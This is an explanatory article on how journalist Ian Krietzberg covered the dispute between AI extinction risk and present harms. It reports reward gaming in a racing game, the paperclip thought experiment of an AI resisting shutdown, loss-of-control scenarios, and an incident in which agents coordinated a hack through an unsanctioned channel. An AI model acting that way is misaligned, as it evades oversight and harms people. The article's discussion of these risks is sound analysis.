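# How Ian Krietzberg has covered the dispute over AI extinction risk and present harms

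## Who is Ian Krietzberg, and what is the dispute he has covered?

Ian Krietzberg is an American journalist who has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since the spring of 2023, first at the financial news site TheStreet, then at the newsletter The Deep View, and since June 2025 at Puck, a membership outlet for business and politics news. He started just as an old disagreement among AI researchers reached the newspapers. Some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone and want governments to make preventing that a priority. Others think such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, lost work, surveillance, fraud, deepfakes and pollution. Many people worry about both, and much of the dispute is over which should take priority.

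### Career and stated aims

Krietzberg joined TheStreet in April 2023, according to Roush's *Tech reporter Krietzberg departs TheStreet for new opportunity*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. At TheStreet he mainly covered AI companies, safety, regulation and ethics, but he also covered Elon Musk's businesses. TheStreet's *Web Media Kit*, a pitch to advertisers from about three years before he arrived, describes the company's audience as "affluent, active investors".

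He left in 2024 and became editor-in-chief of The Deep View, a free daily email about AI, and host of its interview podcast, *The Deep View: Conversations*. He held both posts until May 2025. The newsletter started in May 2023 and, by its own count, grew quickly. It has advertised more than 452,000 readers, including staff at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and its page for advertisers gives a total of 550,000. In a biography from this period, Krietzberg listed the subjects he wanted to follow, including ethics, safety, regulation, neuroscience, venture capital and, "above all", humanity.

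Puck announced his hiring on June 3, 2025, and Krietzberg calls himself its first AI correspondent. He writes its twice-weekly newsletter, *The Hidden Layer*, which goes mostly to paying members. Puck says that chief executives, film moguls and the White House read it, and promises them the inside conversations of Washington, Wall Street, Silicon Valley and Hollywood. His Puck profile page, *Ian Krietzberg*, gives his subject as "the business of A.I.", though it also mentions a battle to separate fact from science fiction. So at all three outlets he has written largely for people who invest in AI, work with it or make decisions about it, rather than for specialists in its dangers.

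Krietzberg describes himself on his website as "devoted to sussing out what's real in a world of synthetic hype". *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism* (Roush, 2026), published by Talking Biz News, relays an interview in which he explains his method. He says he often goes to academics who have studied the questions for decades, and he asks of any claim whether evidence supports it. "The conversation can start and stop there," he said. He also does not use AI to draft articles or summarise documents, because he distrusts any tool that comes between him and a primary source.

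That test suits a reporter who covers many people with something to sell, but it does not affect the two sides of this dispute equally. A reporter can find applicants whom a biased hiring system has rejected. Nobody can produce similar evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened, involving a machine that nobody has built, so the case for taking extinction seriously has to rest on argument and on the behaviour of weaker systems. A journalist who stops where direct evidence stops will probably be harder on forecasts of doom than on reports of present damage, though by the same rule he should be just as hard on a company that promises miracles.

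### What the extinction warnings are about

Extinction risk (also existential risk, or x-risk) is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ends their control over their future. People who give odds of this, usually called p(doom) for "probability of doom", do not always make clear which outcome they mean. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some researchers use p(doom) for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Safety advocates are people and groups that campaign or do research to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.

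Experts mostly worry about two ways AI could lead to extinction. People might use a very capable AI to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure. The stranger possibility is that people might lose control of the AI itself. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, clearly explains the reasoning but concludes that the danger is remote.

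The scenario starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Developers use it to improve AI, including itself. Each improved version is better at making the next one, and the process ends in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

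A very capable machine would still be harmless if it reliably did what its makers intended. Getting it to do so is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Brookings gives the example of an AI agent that researchers trained on a computer racing game. They wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for points, so it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. This mistake is harmless in a game, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment applies it to a superintelligence with the goal of making paper clips. The superintelligence takes resources from every other activity to make more paper clips. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paper clips. It could do all this without malice if it had a badly chosen goal and could outwit anyone who objected.

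### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two short documents brought these ideas to the general public in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, published one of them, an open letter, on March 22. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. The letter also called on lawmakers to create new regulators, track large computing resources, require watermarks to expose synthetic media, establish liability for harm, and fund safety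 research.

More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the open letter early on, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The Decoder, an AI news site, listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report that several names on the early list were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute then began verifying new signatories.

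The extinction statement followed on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that day, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three companies building the technology, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

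Bengio and Russell signed both texts, but the texts make very different demands. The pause letter contains a minimum length for the halt, a threshold and a list of laws, and a laboratory that complied would have had to stop work. The extinction statement is a single sentence and contains no policy, so a chief executive could sign it and go on training models. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says the aim was to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

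### The case for putting present harms first

Within days, people objected to the pause letter, including some whose work it cited. Its first reference is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. All four rejected the use of their work. In their reply, summarised in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

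They did not object to everything. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the recommendations, watermarking included, which they had proposed themselves two years before. Their complaint was that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out and steered the discussion towards imaginary minds. Mitchell put it more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now," she said, "is a privilege that some of us don't have." (The letter does not quite ignore them. Its authors ask about propaganda and the loss of jobs before they get to nonhuman minds and the loss of civilisation.)

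Critics of the focus on extinction risk argue that present harms have identifiable victims and culprits, so legislators know what to forbid and whom to hold responsible. They also argue that legislators' time, newspaper space and research budgets are limited, so whatever goes to distant scenarios is unavailable for harms happening now. Some critics go further and say that talk of doom serves the AI companies, partly through regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage.

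Brookings made the scarcity argument in July 2025, recommending that policymakers and researchers devote most of their time and energy to more urgent risks. Its commentary also argued that progress had slowed and general intelligence looked remote, so there was plenty of time to work on alignment. That forecast has not held up well. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described a year of "breathtaking leaps" in what AI systems do on their own and in how much they speed up AI research. The scarcity argument doesn't depend on the forecast, but it is weaker without it, because a distant problem is easier to postpone.

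### The reply from those who fear extinction

Safety advocates mostly deny that anyone has to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms. In its announcement of the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the harms people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among them. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter calling for three US policies to deal with current and future harms together. Many measures serve both ends. For example, an auditor who can examine a company's model can look for both racial bias and dangerous capabilities.

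Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries. In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the result to argue that fears about AI generally add to one another.

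I would not stretch that far without more evidence, one might reply, since the experiments measured what people felt after reading headlines.

The study has no bearing on the part of the critics' argument that concerns limited committee time and front-page space, since time a parliament spends on superintelligence can't be spent on hiring software. It counts against the simpler claim that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present.

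Warning about extinction may not even be a good way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children were the most effective at mobilising them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

The other answer is that the stakes are high enough to matter even if extinction is unlikely. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction would mean an expected 80 million deaths, and unlike other disasters, extinction would leave nobody to recover from it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay in a collection on resilience, says in its full title that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Axios compared the risk to one in aviation. If Boeing's head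 of safety announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, hardly anyone would find that number reassuringly low.

Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from millions of earlier flights, but there is no such record for superintelligence. The estimates that Axios collected range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei has said 10% to 25%. Hinton has said 10% to 20%, and also that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Multiplying such a guess by the world's eight billion people gives a result that is just as uncertain. But a sceptic who wants to set the risk aside still needs some argument that it is very small, because not knowing the odds is no reason to treat them as zero.

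For a while the public seemed to have lost interest. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) treated the fear of extinction as a fashion of a few years earlier. That changed in September. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Researchers had traded such estimates, known as p(doom), for years, but now they were mainstream news. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that the subject had reached her group chat with reporters who do not cover technology for the first time. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on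 superintelligence. Axios noted that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* had judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, and that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before most of them heard of p(doom).

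## How did he report the extinction warnings of 2023 and 2024?

Krietzberg joined TheStreet between the pause letter and the extinction statement, so he was well placed to report the argument that followed both. None of his surviving articles seems to be devoted to either text, so this section relies on three broader pieces he wrote for TheStreet: a 2023 survey of opinion, an article on AI ethics from autumn 2023, and a March 2024 article about a study that the US State Department paid for. The March 2024 article is by far the most useful because in it he examines a specific case for extinction risk and explains why he doubts it.

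### "At least not right away"

In his survey of opinion, "Artificial Intelligence Isn't Going to Kill Everyone (At Least Not Right Away)", Krietzberg sorts people into doomers, critics and an undecided group. Including the undecided group is a good idea, since plenty of people had no settled view in 2023 and a two-sided account would leave them out. The labels are less even-handed, because "doomer", unlike "critic", isn't neutral.

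The headline flatly denies that AI will kill everyone, but a qualification in brackets limits the denial to the near future. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 could agree with it. The extinction statement gave no date, and few if any of its signatories thought that GPT-4 was about to kill anybody, so the denial doesn't address their worry. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Krietzberg's. The month of publication is uncertain, so it is unclear whether he was responding to the extinction statement or wrote before it.

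### "There's no science in X risk"

By autumn his position was firmer. In "The ethics of artificial intelligence: A path toward responsible AI" he wrote, in his own voice, that AI's ethical issue "has nothing to do with" the superintelligence people fear. In support, he quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI researcher and professor who served as a White House technology adviser in 2021, as saying "There's no science in X risk." Venkatasubramanian did not find arguments about future risks credible or think they should take priority over concrete harms that people can see now.

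A reader can agree with him about priorities and disagree about credibility. A legislator who gives extinction a 5% chance might still start with hiring software, because she knows how to write that law. The claim about credibility needs more support. If "no science" means that nobody has run an experiment on a superintelligence, it is true and undisputed. But it would be false to say that no scientific work bears on the question, because researchers had been studying for years how AI systems come to pursue goals their makers did not intend, as in the racing game.

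Venkatasubramanian also called extinction risk "a ploy by some", "an actual belief by others" and "a cynical tactic by even more". He gave no evidence for those proportions, and later statements from Anthropic staff suggest that cynics are a good deal rarer than he supposed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who insisted when he resigned from the company that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Coxon said that executives and senior researchers express it in private but tone it down for the press. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable systems, likewise said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. These accounts all come from one company, however, and sincere people can be wrong.

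No proponent of extinction risk answers him in the article. Krietzberg did talk to other ethicists, including Brian Green, the director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The center's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces Green's comment that powerful people may do harm without intending to, because "it might just happen as a side effect". Green doesn't limit this point to present systems, and it is similar to what safety advocates say about a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal.

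Krietzberg could easily have found someone to reply. The Center for AI Safety listed among the signatories of the extinction statement Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, two researchers who co-wrote the standard one on deep learning, and one who co-wrote the standard one on reinforcement learning. Their signatures don't prove that AI could cause extinction, but a reader who has just been told that there is no science in the idea would probably want to know that they had signed.

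### The Gladstone report

In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the State Department commissioned a study of AI risk from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs officials on AI safety. Gladstone published the study on March 11, 2024, according to *Avoiding extinction*, GZERO's interview with the firm's chief executive, Jeremie Harris. TIME was the first to report on it, in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

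Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, argued that competition pushes the leading AI companies to spend on capabilities at the expense of safety and security. They feared that someone would steal an advanced model and turn it into a weapon, or that a company would lose control of its own system. By loss of control they meant a future AI becoming so capable that nobody can contain its effects. They defined AGI as AI that can outperform humans in every economically or strategically relevant domain, for example at making long-term plans that would work in the real world.

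Krietzberg covered the study the following week in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. He reported that it cost $250,000 and that TheStreet had reviewed all of its nearly 300 pages. He did not mention that the title page disclaims any connection with the State Department's views, which might have been useful to readers because his headline calls the report "government-commissioned." He accurately summarizes the two dangers and most of the plan, which would create interim safeguards, funding for safety research, an observatory to monitor AI development, a licensing agency and an international regulator. He leaves out the proposals on preparedness, under which officials would agree in advance what counts as a warning sign of an AI emergency. This omission matters because these proposals would help to collect the evidence he finds missing.

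Krietzberg writes that the "glaring hole" in the study is its dependence on AGI. AGI "does not exist", he says, and many experts think it never will, since researchers do not yet understand human intelligence or consciousness and so can hardly replicate them. He adds that the apparent intelligence of current models is a mirage, because they are predictive generators trained on an enormous amount of content. He then reuses Venkatasubramanian's remarks from the ethics article, with "There's no science in X risk" as a display quotation. He notes that the remarks date from the year before, but the layout makes it easy to mistake them for a judgement on Gladstone's study. They can't be, because Venkatasubramanian was speaking months before Gladstone published anything.

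Krietzberg's criticism is stronger when he quotes Gladstone's own concessions. Gladstone concedes that AI companies have reasons to exaggerate how close they are to AGI. It also concedes that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, or that it would behave safely. Its case depends on theory, guided by experiments on weaker systems, a method it says has "significant limitations". Krietzberg complains that Gladstone claims to have evidence for uncontrollable AI but never explores it.

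The executive summary gives some support to that complaint. In it, Harris and colleagues cite an OpenAI announcement and Anthropic's safety policy as evidence that companies take loss of control seriously. For catastrophic risk in general, they cite an earlier study of their own, Dario Amodei's testimony to the Senate, a tweet about malware, and a mathematical paper on why optimal strategies tend to seek power. Most of this is testimony, much of it from the industry. Sympathetic readers noticed the problem too. In *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024) accepted most of the authors' picture, having already believed something like it, but thought they had failed to make a case that would convince "an already informed skeptic".

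### The 4% to 20% estimate

Gladstone asked a few technical sources for the odds of AI leading to "global and irreversible effects", and the answers ran from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg found a later post on X in which Harris (Krietzberg doesn't say which of the two Harrises) put the number of people asked at "5-10". Gladstone had consulted more than 200 people for the whole study, so even ten would be fewer than one in twenty. This was good reporting, and it was fair, because he also printed Harris's remark that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher figures in every case, which didn't help his own argument.

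Krietzberg did leave out the period the estimates cover. Mowshowitz takes them as odds for 2024 alone, which makes them much more startling than the same odds spread over a century. He also points out that a catastrophe is very different from extinction. If a catastrophe means something like a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, he would have given odds near the bottom of the range himself, but he calls 4% to 20% for extinction within the year "crazy high". Krietzberg's article opens with an "extinction-level threat", so a reader could easily mistake the figures for odds of extinction.

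No such disaster happened in 2024. That is very weak evidence against the 4% estimate, which implied a 96% chance of no disaster, and somewhat stronger evidence against the 20% estimate.

### David Bader's verdict

Krietzberg asked David Bader, director of the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, for an outside opinion. Bader saw "a lot of hype" in the study but also "a lot of real-world threats". He liked the idea of securing the AI supply chain and thought the plan was broadly a good way forward, but he doubted that governments could really control AI, by law or otherwise. He thought AGI was a long way off.

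Better security at AI companies and an office to monitor the field would be useful even if the danger were hype and nobody ever built AGI. But Harris and colleagues also wanted licences for developers, criminal liability and emergency powers. They admitted that some of their measures were unprecedented and justified them by the size and urgency of the risk. Anyone who discounts the risk needs another justification for these stricter measures, and Krietzberg didn't ask Bader for one. Mowshowitz, who does believe in the danger, objected more to the details than Bader, who doubted that AGI would come soon. Mowshowitz thought the plan's limits on computing power were too aggressive, and Gladstone replied that the numbers were only examples.

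Krietzberg also quotes two organisations that welcomed the study, Control AI and Fairly Trained. He says its admirers praised its practical suggestions and not "its fear of nonexistent AGI". A reader might object that Control AI probably would not put it that way, and the quotation supports the objection.

Control AI, a safety advocate that campaigns against superintelligence, said publicly that it was "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels". Here "this" most naturally refers to the danger.

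Near the end, Krietzberg asks Bader, "Why not shut it down?" Bader answers that every basic technology can do good or harm, and mentions ballpoint pens, weather satellites and medicines. Krietzberg doesn't challenge this answer, which is reasonable about misuse but doesn't address loss of control, because none of those technologies has plans that its owner could interfere with.

Krietzberg's article contains no interview with the Gladstone report's authors, though they were willing to talk. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the aim was sensible safeguards and not a halt to development, that the team had sought out people sceptical of AI risk, and that a "growing body of data" pointed to possible effects on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Harris didn't say what the data were, and Krietzberg, given his liking for evidence, would have been well suited to ask.

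### Does it matter that AGI does not exist?

The Gladstone report agreed that AGI did not exist, but it was about systems that companies said they meant to build by the end of the decade. The fact that AGI does not exist is an objection to the report only if nobody will build it soon or if it will be harmless once built. Krietzberg argues for the first claim and says very little about the second.

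His argument about feasibility has a gap. He describes AGI as a system with "human-adjacent knowledge" and then discusses the mysteries of cognition and consciousness, but Gladstone's definition concerns only what a system can do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and its engineers did not need to know how a grandmaster thinks or whether the machine was conscious. Calling a language model a predictive generator has the same weakness, because it describes how the model works without setting any obvious limit on what good enough prediction can achieve.

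His only evidence on whether AGI would be dangerous is the absence of direct evidence. But AGI did not exist in March 2024, so direct evidence would have been missing whether AGI was going to be deadly or safe. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, an observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses should not change the odds, so someone who had put the chance of deadly AGI at one in ten should not have changed that estimate.

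There was indirect evidence of danger, because weaker systems had not always done exactly what their makers wanted. If they had, that would have been a reason to worry less. It was unclear in 2024 how far such failures carry over to much stronger systems, and Krietzberg was right that Gladstone had not settled the question. Mowshowitz's reply to people who want proof of the danger before anyone acts is "an exasperated sigh" and the remark that they are not serious, which won't persuade many of them.

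Harris and colleagues had a better reply, which Krietzberg doesn't report. They argued that the worst outcomes are severe and irreversible and that nobody knows how likely they are, so a plan should leave a wide margin for error and use several overlapping controls in case one fails. On its own, this argument would justify expensive precautions against anything horrible enough, so they still need some reason to think the danger is real. But it explains why they would not wait for direct evidence, which might come only with the catastrophe.

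The objection about AGI does not apply to all of Gladstone's warnings. Krietzberg reports its warning that people could use models for disinformation and large cyberattacks, neither of which requires AGI. People could also lose control without an AI turning on its makers. Mowshowitz criticised Gladstone for overlooking the possibility that people gradually and voluntarily hand over control because their competitors are doing it.

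### The argument in late 2026

Krietzberg's doubts about AGI have held up less well than his doubts about Gladstone's evidence. In 2024, automated AI research was one of the speculative steps in the argument for superintelligence. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automating that research, but found that the risks it might bring were less well understood.

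Policymakers have also become less inclined to treat AGI as the point where the danger begins. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that members of Congress and security experts at a meeting broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous systems could threaten global stability, even though the timing is uncertain and people dispute what "AGI" means. On that view, the risks grow as the systems improve.

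By late August 2026 the evidence went beyond theory and toy examples. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The incident is evidence of real systems short of AGI acting together in ways their developer had not authorised. It isn't direct evidence about AGI, and it doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

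## Which present harms has he reported, and how does he weigh them against extinction?

Krietzberg ranks present harms above extinction. In October 2024, Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics and warned at the press conference about AI getting out of control. The next day, in *The Nobel Prize and the mainstreaming of AI’s X-Risk*, Krietzberg called an AI takeover a "scientifically dubious, hypothetical scenario". He concluded that the greatest danger "lies in losing sight of the current environment" and of what the algorithms can really do. The current harms he listed were algorithmic bias, environmental damage, exploitation of workers, data privacy, fraud and deepfake harassment.

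In the same article he writes that current models could do "plenty of catastrophic damage" if people let them run in risky settings without supervision, but he rejects the idea of a superintelligence taking over.

Krietzberg also argues that putting the present first would sacrifice little even if he were wrong about superintelligence. He writes that society would be ready for more powerful models if governments properly governed today's AI, by which he means accountability, transparency, privacy rights, human oversight of decisions and an easy way to intervene. He calls this "the simple fact of the matter", but it isn't a simple fact. Some of these measures would carry over to more powerful models, and safety advocates also want people to be able to stop a system. But human oversight only works if the human can tell when to step in and the system doesn't interfere, and privacy rights don't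 help with either. Much of the dispute between the two sides is over whether those conditions will hold for machines far more capable than their overseers.

### Pollution from data centres

Of the present harms he reported, Krietzberg gave the most evidence for air pollution. On December 13, 2024, in *The public health crisis of AI*, he reported new research from UC Riverside and Caltech on how data centres affect people's lungs and hearts. The paper, *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), traces the pollution to three sources: diesel backup generators on site, the power stations that supply the electricity, and the factories that make the hardware. Its main estimates cover the power stations. The researchers calculated how much fine dust and other pollutants the stations emit, then used COBRA, a simplified model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate the resulting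 illness and deaths and their monetary cost.

Han and colleagues projected about 1,300 premature deaths in the United States in 2030, along with 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and a cost that could exceed $20 billion, double that of coal-based steelmaking. They also cite an estimate of 93,886 American deaths from outdoor air pollution in 2019, and 1,300 would be about 1.4% of that.

These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. For example, if the backup generators in Virginia emitted a tenth of what their permits allow, they would cause 13 to 19 deaths a year and cost $220 million to $300 million. At the full permitted level, the cost would be ten times as high.

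Krietzberg reported the main projections accurately and told readers that the study had not been peer reviewed. He also included its estimate for 2023, about $5.6 billion, which shows how much of the 2030 figure comes from expected growth. But his headline goes further than the research by blaming AI, since the projections cover all American data centres, which do plenty of other work.

He also left out the study's finding that the burden is very uneven. In poor counties such as Meigs County, Ohio, the cost per household could be more than 200 times what it is elsewhere. This may be the study's most useful finding for anyone who puts present harms first.

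He included a real-world case. In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, told the EPA that Elon Musk's company xAI had installed some 18 gas turbines to power its computing cluster in Memphis, a city that already had poor air. The turbines were running when the group complained. In November it wrote again, saying that there were now more turbines, that they had no permit and that they were giving off formaldehyde and other chemicals.

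The article ends with Krietzberg's reply to Google, which had told him that AI could help with the climate crisis. He wrote that this view overlooks the "current and near-term impacts" of investing so intensely in the technology. The 1,300 deaths fall under "near-term", since they were six years away. Within a month, he followed with lead stories on data centres' energy use and the strain on the grid. At Puck in November 2025, he wrote about AI companies' enthusiasm for nuclear power and safety experts' fears that weaker regulation would make it riskier.

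### Chatbots and the people who use them

Krietzberg could collect evidence about chatbots himself. The issue that carried the pollution story also covered Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial companions. A second lawsuit had linked it to violent personality changes and worsening mental health in young users, and the company had just announced a separate model for teenagers and work on detecting sensitive messages. Krietzberg tried the app while posing as a 16-year-old. He found bigger disclaimers and less suggestive characters than in his previous test, but his sensitive messages still triggered no intervention. This was a quick check by one person, and he doesn't report how many messages he sent, but it is direct evidence about a product that teenagers were using that day.

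He went further in "Id, Ego & A.I.", a September 2025 Puck article about Ash, a therapy chatbot from the start-up Slingshot AI. According to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025), investors had put $93 million into the company, 50,000 people had used Ash in testing, and the founders wanted to ease a shortage of mental health providers. Krietzberg interviewed one of the founders, downloaded the app right after the call, and later sent his chat transcripts to a psychiatrist at UCLA. This was sensible because it let a clinician with no product to sell read what the chatbot had written.

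The article opens with Krietzberg telling Ash that one of his best friends had moved to Boston. Ash asked whether the two had tried to keep in touch by phone. He texted the friend the next day, which he says he was planning to do anyway. Puck limits the rest of the article, including the psychiatrist's verdict, to subscribers. Whatever the verdict was, a conversation about missing a friend can't show how Ash would treat someone in a crisis.

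At The Deep View, he had already covered other ways chatbots fail their users. In March 2025 the publication led with his story about ChatGPT telling a father that he had killed two of his sons, and in April with one about ChatGPT's habit of agreeing with users.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

His weakest forecast about a present harm concerned deepfakes. In spring 2024, The Deep View's *Deepfakes spiked more than 245% this year* relayed figures from Sumsub, an online identity verification company. Sumsub had found 245% more deepfakes worldwide in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, and 303% more in the United States. Krietzberg gives no counts, and a rise from 20 cases to 69 would also be 245%. He also doesn't mention that a verification company can benefit from fear of deepfakes, though he is usually quick to notice such interests.

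He then predicted, in his own voice, that AI's effect on that year's elections "will likely be profoundly negative". The support he offered was Sumsub's finding of "noticeable growth" in countries about to vote, which is evidence that people were making deepfakes but not that anyone changed a vote because of them. The same issue of The Deep View contained some evidence on the other side. OpenAI had shut down five covert influence operations that were using ChatGPT, and said they did not appear to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from it. (OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting that to be true.)

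On December 17, The Deep View published a story by Krietzberg headlined "AI didn’t have a huge impact on 2024 elections".

Pornographic deepfakes would have been a stronger example, because they hurt the person in them regardless of their effect on elections. He gave them half a sentence in the spring article. His later lead stories in The Deep View were about how easy deepfakes are to make and how hard they are to spot. One, in August 2024, covered a program that could produce a deepfake in under five seconds, and another, in February 2025, covered a study that found most people can't identify them.

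### Jobs and inequality

Krietzberg wrote about AI and work from his first year covering AI. In "US Expert Warns of One Overlooked AI Risk", published by TheStreet in 2023, the software executive Srinivas Mukkamala predicts that AI will bring unprecedented inequality and leave 99% of people behind. The article gives no data to support the 99% figure. Mukkamala may have learned a good deal about what AI can do from running a software business, but that doesn't obviously qualify him to forecast the distribution of income.

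He returned to the subject at Puck in 2025 with "The A.I. Jobpocalypse, Revisited", which Puck lists among his articles but keeps behind its paywall. The title likens job losses to an apocalypse, but doesn't make clear whether he expected them on that scale or was mocking the idea.

Krietzberg's description of a proposal from Senator Mark Kelly that September is a clearer sign of his view. Kelly wanted AI companies to pay into a federal fund for infrastructure and retraining, and Krietzberg described them in his own words as the companies "threatening to replace American workers". He has also reported on people whose work AI is changing but not necessarily eliminating, such as nurses in hospitals that use generative AI and academics who want to keep it out of their classrooms.

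### Bias and surveillance

Krietzberg lists bias first among current harms, and in the Nobel article he calls the biases of current models "unsolvable", but he seems to have written few articles about it. He seems to have written little about surveillance either. The closest of his lead stories to that subject is probably a November 2024 report in The Deep View on the hidden market in data about people's bodies.

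This gap is strange because bias is the harm best suited to his test of whether evidence supports a claim. An auditor can send a hiring system two applications that differ only in the name and compare the results.

The demands of a daily business newsletter may explain some of it. Between October 2 and October 15, 2024, The Deep View ran 11 lead stories under his byline. Seven were about technology companies or their money, one was about extinction, and none was about bias or surveillance. Each issue also had several shorter items, so the headlines give only a rough idea of his interests. His choice of subjects alone would suggest that he ranks business above both present harms and extinction. The evidence that he ranks present harms above extinction is what he wrote in the Nobel article.

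### Does he ask the same of every forecast?

Mass unemployment and the deaths in the pollution study are also predictions. If extinction warnings fail because nobody has direct evidence of the future, these predictions should have the same problem.

For pollution, the best case for Krietzberg's ranking is the strength of the evidence, which has little to do with whether a harm is present or future. Researchers have long measured what power stations emit and how fine dust affects people who breathe it. Han and colleagues had to guess how much electricity data centres will use in 2030, but the damage that burning coal does to the lungs was already known. The argument for extinction includes steps that nobody has observed, such as an AI improving itself into a superintelligence, so it is reasonable to trust that argument less.

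The same defence works for modest forecasts about jobs, because machines have been putting people out of work for over two centuries and economists have studied what happened to those workers. It doesn't work for Mukkamala's forecast, because he predicts inequality without precedent.

Krietzberg complained that the Gladstone report had no direct evidence about AGI, and he tracked down how few people its estimate of 4% to 20% came from. Mukkamala's 99% figure, by contrast, was based on no sample at all, yet it appeared under a headline that called him an expert.

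One could reply that Krietzberg was only reporting what Mukkamala thought, which is fair, although he was reporting what Gladstone thought as well. There is also a difficulty about what the 99% would require. If AI is to leave nearly everyone behind by doing their work better than they can, it will need to be close to AGI as Gladstone defined it. Someone who calls AGI science fiction should find that version of the forecast just as hard to believe. (A few owners could perhaps collect most of the gains from much weaker AI, in which case the difficulty goes away.)

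He also worries about long-term dangers that don't involve a takeover. In the same email as the Nobel article, he summarised a report on AI agents by a group that included former OpenAI board member Helen Toner. One of the risks was that people would gradually lose their skills, leaving them dependent on the machines and vulnerable. Krietzberg called this "the major one in my mind". He gives no evidence that it will happen, and it is quite close to Mowshowitz's fear that people will gradually hand over control.

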